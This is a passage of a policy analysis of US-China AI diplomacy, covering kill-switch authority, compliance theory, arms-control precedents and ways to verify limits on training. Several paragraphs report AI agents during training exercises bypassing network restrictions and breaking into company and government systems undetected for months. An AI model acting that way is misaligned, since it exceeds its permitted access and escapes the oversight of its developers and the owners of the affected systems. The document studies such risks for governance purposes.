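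A bill introduced in July would give the president clearer authority by letting the homeland security secretary order a company to slow or shut down an AI system that could cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). A company that ignored the order could be fined up to $20 million a day, or $600 million for 30 days. Investors valued Anthropic at more than $900 billion in June. A month of fines would be less than 0.1% of that, so a company that expected to win the race might pay them rather than comply.

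Xi faces fewer legal obstacles and probably needs legal authority less. The CAC's 2023 rules cover services offered to the public but exempt in-house research, so they are a poor legal basis for stopping a training run. But party leaders can act through other channels. In November 2020, regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's stock market listing two days before trading was due to start. If Xi gave a Chinese technology company an order about a single training run, the company would almost certainly obey within a month and could not expect a court to block the order.

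Xi's difficulty is more likely to be finding out about a dangerous training run. No Chinese body specialises in judging the risks of frontier models, and the agencies that might notice such a run report through different senior leaders. Finding out about a military project would be even harder, because civilian testers could not inspect it without the armed forces' permission.

American companies may also fail to notice what is happening in their own systems. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests bypassed network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish being technically able to stop a system from having someone with the information,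 authority and time to decide to stop it. OpenAI got the information about two months late, longer than the month allowed here for the whole response.

| | A civilian run the leader knows about | A run nobody has reported |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Probably, if the company cooperates; uncertain if it sues | Unlikely |
| **China** | Almost certainly | Unlikely, especially in the armed forces |

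Xi could order compliance with an AI agreement more confidently than an American president could. But he might be no better at learning that such an order was necessary, and he would have fewer independent auditors and journalists to tell him. The common belief that he could deliver an agreement more easily is therefore only partly right.

### Fewer laboratories than factories

Frontier AI might be easier to control than exports or foam factories because so few organisations develop it. A China Focus essay bases this argument on the failure of American trade policy. Tariffs reduced China's share of US imports by eight percentage points between 2017 and 2024, but total imports kept rising as companies moved their purchases to countries such as Vietnam and Mexico. The essay puts the number of Chinese exporters at 50,000, but estimates that perhaps two dozen organisations in the two countries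 hold the frontier chips and models, and that their chief executives "can be summoned by name".

Arithmetic and China's ban on CFC-11 both support this. If each of the 24 organisations had a 98 per cent chance of complying in a given year, the rate used earlier for data centres, all of them would comply in about 62 per cent of years. Each of 50,000 exporters would need a 99.999 per cent chance of complying each year for the group to match that. About 50 licensed chemical producers largely obeyed the CFC-11 ban, but many small foam makers did not.

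But a government can monitor a small number of companies more easily than it can control them. Only a few state-owned Chinese companies sold missile parts and magnets to Pakistan, and they still caused Beijing trouble. American AI companies are richer than those exporters ever were, and the U.S. government increasingly depends on them, so officials may hesitate to order any of them to stop. The Pentagon has awarded contracts worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Patell and Guest.

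The number of organisations also depends on what an agreement limits. Two dozen is a fair estimate for the largest training runs, so a treaty covering only those would fit the few-firms argument. A limit on smaller runs would cover many more laboratories, and a rule about how people use AI would cover millions of users.

China Focus itself expects the advantage to fade. Chinese laboratories are selling access to their models across Southeast Asia and the Middle East, and some companies publish their models' weights, which let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. Maldonado points out that nobody can recall such a model once it is public. If the two governments wanted to restrict one, they would have to act before its developer published it, while they still had only one company to deal with.

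## What have US-China AI talks shown so far?

The American and Chinese governments discussed the dangers of AI on at least five publicly known occasions between May 2024 and November 2026. The talks have produced a sentence about nuclear weapons, a dialogue, a channel for reporting AI incidents and a reported understanding about military decisions. None of these limits how either country develops frontier AI.

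| Round | Who led | What they agreed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | White House and State Department officials; a Foreign Ministry official | Nothing announced | No second round under President Joe Biden |
| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | No public method of checking |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | New talks on AI safety, according to press reports | Talks in New York four months later |
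| New York and Washington, September 2026 | Bessent and He Lifeng, then Trump and Xi | A dialogue and an incident channel | Another exchange due in November |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent | No explanation of how it would work |

### From diplomats to trade negotiators

Biden and Xi had agreed to the Geneva talks when they met in California in November 2023. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. In separate accounts published afterward, the Americans reported raising China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese reported objecting to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

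Biden and Xi got further in Lima that November. Both governments published the same commitment, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They probably gave up little by agreeing to this, because neither was known to want a machine to make that decision.

According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, the United States and China agreed at the Beijing summit to start new talks on AI safety. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit does not mention AI, though it lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and the return of American poultry to the Chinese market. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found no explicit mention of technology competition in either government's account of the meeting.

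Those talks took place in New York on 20 September, with different people in charge. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation and met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is a report on trade that mentions AI in one sentence at the end. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the talks the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism.

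Moving AI into trade talks had the advantage that Bessent and He already met regularly and had deals to protect. But it also left the subject to people who neither test AI models nor command troops.

### Two texts, one day apart

Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and the incident channel during Xi's visit to Washington later that week. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match almost word for word. Both governments promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

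The two governments' accounts differ mainly in the name they use for the technology. Berkowitz reported that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The Chinese text, published a day later, uses "AI" throughout. This doesn't change what the channel covers, since Trump uses his term for AI in general, but the mismatch is a reason for caution when only one government reports an agreement.

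Bessent described a fuller agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary listed neither topic, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

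It is unclear whether the November exchange happened as a separate meeting. The governments had not announced a date for one by 17 November, two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the leaders' conversation may have been the exchange.

### What did the presidents agree in Shenzhen?

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should communicate more to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Its summary of Trump's remarks doesn't mention AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI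 at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement to set up "minimum guardrails" but doesn't say what they would be.

The understanding on military decisions comes from an interview Bessent gave to CNBC the next day. Xinhua's account of the meeting contains nothing about military decisions. AsiaOne quotes two different versions of the understanding from Bessent, that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation" should start without a human.

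These are very different promises. Suppose an officer launches an operation against 500 targets and lets an AI system choose and strike each one. The officer has kept the narrower promise, because a human started the operation, but has broken the broader one up to 500 times. A foreign government could not tell which promise the American armed forces were supposed to follow, or whether the Chinese armed forces had received either.

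The Lima statement is firmer in this respect because it covers one kind of decision and both governments published it. Nine days after the Shenzhen meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

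### An incident that might not count

The AI channel agreed on in September has a Cold War precedent. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) explains that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which still exchange messages at any hour. Two months after the September agreement, the AI channel had no publicly named staff, and the governments had not said which incidents they must report or what the other side should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, warned that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

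In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models got into non-public parts of an Australian government site for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Whether Washington should have told Beijing is debatable. The site belonged to a third country and the damage was small, but a model that breaks into one government's system might break into another's. American officials also could not have warned Beijing until OpenAI had noticed the intrusion and told them.

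### What each theory would have predicted

The simple race model is the prisoner's dilemma. The high-risk model is the trust dilemma, in which two states fear a catastrophe enough to prefer mutual restraint. According to the fragmentation account, ministries, armed forces and firms will shape or obstruct what their leaders agree to. The predictions below were made after the events, which makes it easier to fit them to what happened.

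| | Simple race model | High-risk model | Fragmentation account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements | Only promises that slow nobody down | Limits on development, or serious talks about them | Narrow promises that few people have to carry out |
| Follow-up | Little, and nothing that reveals progress | Prompt and detailed | Slow, with gaps over who does what |
| Public statements | One message from each government | Alarm from both governments | Conflicting messages from within a government |
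| Evidence against it | A costly limit that both sides keep | Two fearful leaders who don't even seek a limit | Two willing leaders who fail although nobody at home objects |

The simple race model's central prediction is that neither government will accept a limit that would slow its laboratories, and so far neither has. A hotline is compatible with a race because a country can use one and keep training models. The model explains the timing of the talks less well. The payoffs it assumes were much the same in 2024 and 2026, yet the talks stopped for two years and then produced several agreements within months. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects would also fit the model poorly if it helped a rival release better models sooner, but it hasn't happened yet.

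The high-risk model does badly if both leaders were frightened. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had told the UN Security Council that AI threatened global security. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, followed by ways for governments to verify one another's commitments and a global alert system. Trump and Xi adopted something like the alert system, but only for their two countries, and did not adopt the other proposals.

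Trump does not seem to have been frightened of AI. He had dismissed existential fears about it as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. In a trust dilemma, a frightened Xi would have behaved much as the simple race model predicts if he expected an unworried Trump to race. The talks are evidence against the claim that fear had already made restraint attractive to both leaders, but they do not show what two frightened leaders would do.

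Conflicting messages are the best evidence for the fragmentation account. On 24 September, with Xi in Washington, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (Department of Justice). Bessent had proposed the incident channel to He Lifeng that same week. The missing staff and definitions also fit a government that hasn't yet settled who does the work.

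The fragmentation account's more important failure is its prediction that domestic bodies will block agreements that leaders want. No public evidence suggests that a ministry, legislature or company blocked one in these talks. The clearest objection to stronger rules came from the president. Several of the companies that would have to obey such rules were asking for them, although Roytburg notes that American technology leaders were not united. In September, both governments published matching texts within a day, which is fast for divided bureaucracies. However, nothing signed so far has needed a vote in Congress or much effort from a laboratory, so the talks have not yet tested the obstacles that the theory describes.

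A change of government is a different kind of division, and it may explain part of the gap between Geneva and New York. Biden's officials left in January 2025, and the new administration started again with a different department in charge. But the election cannot be the whole explanation, because there was no second round in the eight months between the Geneva meeting and Biden's departure.

### Could Trump and Bessent have been working together?

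How strongly the conflicting messages support fragmentation depends on whether they were deliberate. Suppose an observer starts with equal confidence in the three accounts. She thinks an incident channel with no accompanying limits had a 60 per cent chance of appearing under the simple race model, 60 per cent under fragmentation and 20 per cent under the high-risk model. Once the channel appears, her confidence in the high-risk model falls from 33 to 14 per cent. Her confidence in each of the others rises to 43 per cent, so the channel doesn't help her choose between them.

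Suppose a divided government is three times as likely as a united one to send conflicting messages. When she reads Trump's post and Bessent's proposal, her confidence in fragmentation rises from 43 to 69 per cent. But a united government might send both messages on purpose, with the president reassuring his supporters while his Treasury secretary negotiates. If united governments send conflicting messages as often as divided ones do, her confidence stays at 43 per cent.

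Some evidence suggests that Trump and Bessent did not really disagree. The White House announced the channel for reporting incidents late on 25 September, the day after Trump's post. Such a channel does not change the rules for AI developers, so Trump could have meant what he wrote and still approved Bessent's proposal.

The dispute over chips is just as ambiguous. Roytburg lists looser American chip controls among Xi's main requests in September. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to tighten them, including for data centres abroad where Chinese organisations rent computing power. Bessent had earlier described differences between his department and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over such restrictions, so this could be one agency making a deal harder for another to negotiate. But after the summit Bessent credited Trump with a "very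 firm line" on chips and said that all officials were following his instructions. That would fit a single actor bargaining hard, though Bessent had an obvious reason to deny a quarrel.

### Mistrust and the fear of losing a lead

One simpler explanation for much of the same evidence is mistrust. Governments that do not trust each other will agree to talk and to send warnings, but will avoid anything that exposes their laboratories or depends on the other side's honesty. In 2026, Trump suspected that warnings about AI were meant to help China, while Chinese officials and state-backed media suspected that Amodei's warnings were meant to help the United States. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, Harding (2026) proposed judging the September summit by whether China had made measurable progress on its earlier commitments. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting by sharing limited technical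 information that reveals nothing sensitive, but warned that distrust might hinder even that.

Mistrust explains the lack of verification at least as well as fragmentation does. It is worse at explaining why a government would contradict itself in public, or why its fact sheet would omit an AI agreement it had just made. The two can also reinforce each other, because a government that hears different things from different American officials has more reason to doubt all of them.

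The American position closely fits the simple race model, in which a state fears losing its lead. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and Bessent called American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

It also raises a problem for *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the two-state model discussed earlier. In that model, a wide gap makes the stronger state more willing to pause and the weaker one more eager to race. In 2026 the United States, which was ahead, rejected new limits, while China called for cooperation on safety. But Xi did not offer to pause. According to the Chinese account of the Washington talks, reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), he proposed more dialogue and joint action against misuse. These steps would place little burden on China's laboratories,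 while the looser chip controls he wanted would help them catch up. China had also launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, so appearing responsible may also have had diplomatic value.

### What should the talks be for?

American analysts disagree about what would count as success. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations sets the strictest standard, counting only binding limits as success. The talks have not produced any yet, and all the theories above would predict that such limits are the hardest outcome to achieve.

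Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, emphasises crisis management. The incident channel is a step towards this and requires little from either country's companies. It could also help two governments that are racing and distrust each other, since neither gains from mistaking an accident for an attack. Its value depends on details the governments have not published.

The Center for American Progress favours talks on loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human direction. Both countries have an interest in preventing this whichever is ahead, and American negotiators could build on Xi's repeated phrase about human control. But the phrase can also refer to military commanders or to the state's control over companies, so the two sides could agree on it and mean different things.

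Dodge and Hochberg reject the assumption that Beijing would try to keep a serious agreement. They expect it to cheat deliberately, which would be an ordered breach rather than an unseen one, in the terms used for the Soviet and Chinese cases. The Soviet germ weapons programme was an ordered breach, while China's export record is more mixed. The AI talks offer no evidence either way, because Beijing has not yet made a promise on AI that it would gain much by breaking.

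## Which kinds of agreement hold up when governments are divided?

A leader who signs an AI agreement commits many people who took no part in the talks, such as engineers and provincial officials. Scholars have debated since the early 1990s why governments break treaties, and the answer partly determines how best to write an agreement that these people will follow.

### Unable or unwilling

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argued that governments seldom break a treaty deliberately. Violations more often happen because the text is unclear, the state lacks the staff, money or skill to carry it out, or the change takes longer than the treaty allowed. They admitted that nobody can measure how often states comply, so they were assuming that states generally intend to. They defended this assumption by arguing that officials follow rules by habit, and that once a treaty has become one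 of those rules, an official who wants to ignore it has to persuade everyone else. Opponents usually argue about what the text means instead of trying to ignore it.

A government's capacity to carry out a treaty matters most when the treaty is meant to change what private actors do. Only governments test nuclear weapons, so any government can obey a test ban by doing nothing. But a government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide by 30 per cent has to change what power stations and drivers do. Chayes and Chayes suggest that such a state may count as complying once it has passed the laws and set up the administration.

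In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agreed that compliance was generally good and that enforcement had little to do with it. But they thought this was often because states write treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. If the United States and China banned only training runs far larger than either could afford, both would comply perfectly.

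Other evidence favours this view. In one set of environmental agreements, those that demanded more change tended to have stronger enforcement (a correlation of 0.74). The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999, which limits air pollution in Europe and North America, has clear terms and gave its members enough time to comply. Yet statistical tests found no sign that members with more political capacity complied better.

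If a province let a data centre exceed a training limit, Chayes and Chayes would ask whether its officials understood the limit and could measure a training run, and might send them instruments. Downs and colleagues would ask what the province gained, and would raise the penalty for a breach. When a firm is responsible for the breach, both remedies may be necessary, because the penalty applies to the firm and the instruments go to the officials. For example, foam makers saved money by using CFC-11, and inspectors had no equipment to detect it.

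A government can also use firms to evade its own promises. World trade rules prohibited import quotas, so the Nixon administration arranged for Japanese steelmakers to limit their American sales "voluntarily". A state that had promised not to train large models could similarly let a company train them, so an AI agreement has to cover what a state permits as well as what it does.

### Officers who meet every year

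In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. In May 1972 the US Navy secretary, John Warner, and the head of the Soviet navy, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required a ship following another to stay far enough away to avoid a collision, but set no minimum distance and left that to the captains. It also banned crews from simulating attacks by aiming their guns at passing ships. The navies reported incidents to each other through officers at their embassies and met each year to review complaints.

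Naval officers helped write the agreement and then ran it, knowing they would have to explain any incident to their counterparts at the next meeting. Dangerous encounters became less frequent, and the reviews continued even as relations worsened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But the agreement was shallow by the standard of Downs and colleagues, since neither navy wanted collisions. It also could not prevent incidents that leaders wanted. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea because Moscow did not accept their right to pass through its coastal waters. The two foreign ministers had to settle that dispute.

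The American and Chinese defence ministries agreed in 1998 to hold regular talks on safety at sea, but the agreement did not at first include detailed rules for ships and aircraft. When an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach someone in Beijing who would talk to them. In August 2022 China cancelled the talks to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. The talks resumed in April 2024.

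An AI incident channel would be more useful if model testers and military officers helped staff it, because diplomats may not know what has happened. But direct contact avoids slow intermediaries only while political leaders allow it, and they are most likely to forbid it when relations are bad.

### A duty to pass laws

Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each member to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent germ weapons on its territory, which makes governments responsible for what private laboratories do. But the article sets no deadline, and the United States, which joined in 1975, did not pass its main law against private germ weapons until 1990.

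A law also does little if nobody is looking for violations. Japan passed a law against biological weapons in 1982. In 1993, members of the religious group Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a roof in Tokyo. They had used a harmless strain, and although neighbours complained about the smell, the authorities did not recognise the spraying as a biological attack until years later.

In 2004, after it emerged that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology abroad through a secret network, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 extended the duty to legislate to every country. Governments must have effective laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from private groups, and must control exports and secure dangerous materials. A committee collects national reports and matches countries that need help with those that can offer it, but it cannot punish anyone. Nearly all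 governments have sent at least one report, though the reports are better evidence of which laws exist than of whether anyone enforces them.

For AI, a treaty duty to pass domestic legislation would mainly help by giving officials a power they might otherwise lack. No American law is designed to let the president stop a training run. If a treaty required such a law, Congress would have to decide whether to pass it before a crisis. If Congress refused, China would at least learn that the president could not deliver what he had promised.

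### Money first, penalties later

The Montreal Protocol's members adopted a procedure in 1992 for countries that miss their targets. A country can report itself, and a committee of ten members then works out what went wrong and recommends a plan. The members can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the country's privileges under the treaty. A separate fund pays poorer countries to replace the banned chemicals.

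Russia was the hardest early case for the Montreal Protocol. In 1995 it told the other members that it could not stop making CFCs by the 1996 deadline. The members offered support but also asked for detailed reports and restricted Russia's CFC exports, over its objections. Foreign donors helped pay to close the factories, and production ended in 2000, almost five years late. In the meantime, smugglers sold Russian CFCs in the West.

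Both sides of the compliance debate can cite this case as support. Russia lacked money and received it, as Chayes and Chayes would advise, but the other members also used trade restrictions. The procedure depends on a government knowing about the breach and being willing to admit it. It did not prevent the return of CFC-11 in eastern China, which some local officials helped hide.

An AI agreement could borrow the practice of having governments report their own violations. A government that found an illegal training run at home would have a reason to disclose it if other members first responded with an inquiry rather than retaliation. Payments would probably matter less to the largest AI companies than they did to Russian chemical plants, but they could persuade indebted Chinese cities with idle computing centres to accept a limit.

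### Foreign inspectors beside a national regulator

A government can carefully check its own compliance with a treaty and still not reassure anyone else. Under President Reagan, the Defense Department set up a legal unit to check that each missile defence test complied with the ABM Treaty. Chayes and Chayes report that the unit applied its rules conscientiously. But the rules were secret, no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and they depended on design details that outsiders could not always observe.

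China's National Nuclear Safety Administration licenses and inspects the country's civilian reactors. Since 1989, inspectors from the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency have also been able to check that nuclear material at certain civilian sites stays in civilian use. The Chinese regulator belongs to a ministry under Communist Party leadership, so it is not independent in the Western sense. But it has technical expertise and only a few large operators to oversee, and China has had no publicly known major reactor accident.

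The inspections are narrow because China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, chooses which sites to offer and keeps its military sites closed to the IAEA. China also stopped declaring its stocks of civilian plutonium after 2017, and the agency could not force it to continue because the declarations were voluntary. The public first heard of damaged fuel at the Taishan plant in June 2021, when CNN reported on a warning that the French company Framatome had sent to Washington. The Chinese regulator then confirmed the damage and called it normal. Outside inspectors can therefore check a competent regulator's work, but only at the sites and on the questions that the government has agreed to open to them.

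### Three proposals for AI

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, includes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft discussed earlier, would limit training by computing power. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers what could make such limits unworkable before governments decide to adopt them. Barnett also worked on the draft agreement, so the paper and the draft are not independent assessments.

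| Proposal | Who must act at home | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | An independent regulator that licenses AI development | Illegal work continues until foreign monitors or spies find it |
| Draft agreement | A legislature, then an agency with power to punish | The other country can demand an explanation, impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack the site |
| Barnett's plan | Agencies that track chips, and armed forces that own some | Nobody can verify a limit on training |

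*A Narrow Path* proposes letting national regulators shut down training runs, revoke licences and even dissolve companies. It also proposes that they have adequate independence from politicians, which a Chinese regulator is unlikely to get. Local officials might protect a laboratory that brought their region jobs and prestige, and the regulator might agree to overlook one small violation after another. A laboratory could also train several parts of a model, each below the licensing limit, and combine them after the audit.

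Judging by the nuclear industry, a more realistic demand is that regulators be competent and open to inspection. Foreign experts could give local offices equipment and training, and see how those offices worked while doing so. There is a similar problem in the United States, where the White House pushed out the head of CAISI in April. No regulator could save the agreement if China's leaders decided to leave it once the country could make its own advanced chips.

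The draft agreement deals directly with private breaches. Each country must prevent any entity in its jurisdiction from using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model. Within 120 days, it must also move every group of chips more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. Each country needs an agency that can punish illegal research, and must pass whatever laws the agency requires. Doing this in 120 days would be very fast for the United States. After the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, Congress took 18 months to pass the law that applied it to companies.

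Some of the draft's rules fit a unified state better than a divided one. Anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed" to be trying to build superintelligence, so the draft initially presumes the same intent behind an engineer's mistake as behind a secret national programme. Inspectors can visit a suspected site at short notice only if the executive council agrees unanimously. The United States and China would both sit on the council, so either could block a visit to its own territory, perhaps only because its armed forces objected.

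The Chemical Weapons Convention has the opposite rule, under which a visit goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. But no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so a stronger rule does not guarantee that anyone will use it.

The draft would handle some unseen breaches better. A country that discovers an illegal run at home would have to report it and stop it, as under the Montreal procedure, though the draft doesn't provide for leniency in return. Employees who reveal violations would get legal protection and could receive asylum abroad. A suspected country would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. These deadlines are much shorter than the months of delay considered earlier, but they may be too short for a government that has to find out what its own laboratory did.

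Barnett warns that smuggled chips may leave no records, and that armed forces may refuse to let anyone count theirs. Companies could also use their growing wealth to lobby against limits. He recommends that governments start tracking chips now, and encourage small users to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips. Renting would leave fewer organisations for a later agreement to control.

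Better training methods would have the opposite effect. According to the draft agreement, 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations and about a week to perform a hundredth as many. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slower rate, a model that takes those chips two years to train today could be trained on them in a week a little over four years from now. At the faster rate, this would be possible in less than 14 months. Anyone with half a million dollars could then break a limit that only a few dozen organisations could break today. Both works therefore also propose restricting research into better methods. This research would be harder to check than chips because a few people with ordinary computers could do some of it.

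### Inspections that reveal too much

All these proposals depend on inspections, which Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* are the main obstacle to arms control. As Katzke and Futerman summarise the trade-off, inspectors must see enough to know that a state is complying, but not so much that what they learn threatens its security. For some weapons, no level of inspection meets both conditions. AI is a difficult case because the same chips can be used to serve customers, train a forbidden model or plan a military operation, so inspectors may have to look closely to tell how they are being used. A list of data centres would also help an enemy choose targets.

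Internal divisions make this trade-off worse in two ways. First, a rival that trusts a government's intentions but doubts its control has to inspect the laboratories as well. In the earlier example, catching rogue laboratories took far more monitoring than either government would pay for. Second, the benefits and harms of an agreement are spread unevenly within a country. Suppose an agreement would be worth 10 to a country, and inspections would expose secrets worth 4. A unified state would accept. But if the armed forces bore the whole loss and received only 2 of the benefit, they would be worse off by 2 and might block the agreement.

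Katzke and Futerman reply that inspections do not have to strike a perfect balance, because in their trust dilemma restraint is worthwhile even when compliance is doubtful. This addresses the concerns of a leader who shares their view of the danger, but not those of a general who mainly wants to keep his data centre secret. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) predicts that, while AI security remains a low priority, states will accept only inspections that are less costly than those for nuclear weapons.

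Negotiators have sometimes limited what inspectors can learn while still letting them check compliance. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors at the gate of a former missile plant could weigh departing vehicles and sometimes X-ray them, but could not go inside. For AI, the draft agreement would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, a state could switch off its chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm this. The inspectors would learn little about what the chips had been used for, but the state could not use them while they were off.

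Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose building the inspection into the chips. A security processor beside each AI chip would confirm facts about what the chip had done, ideally without revealing anything else. Each side might suspect the other of hiding a back door in the design, so every chip could carry two such processors, one from each side, and lock itself if the processors' results differed. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the added cost from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price.

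Independent testers would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they checked one in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. The hardest part to design is the tamper-proof case around the processors, which both sides would have to trust.

Such chips could reassure a foreign government even if the company using them was dishonest and the national regulator was weak. They would also let a government check its own firms. But they could not show what was happening on older chips without the processors, or on any chips that an army had kept out of the system.
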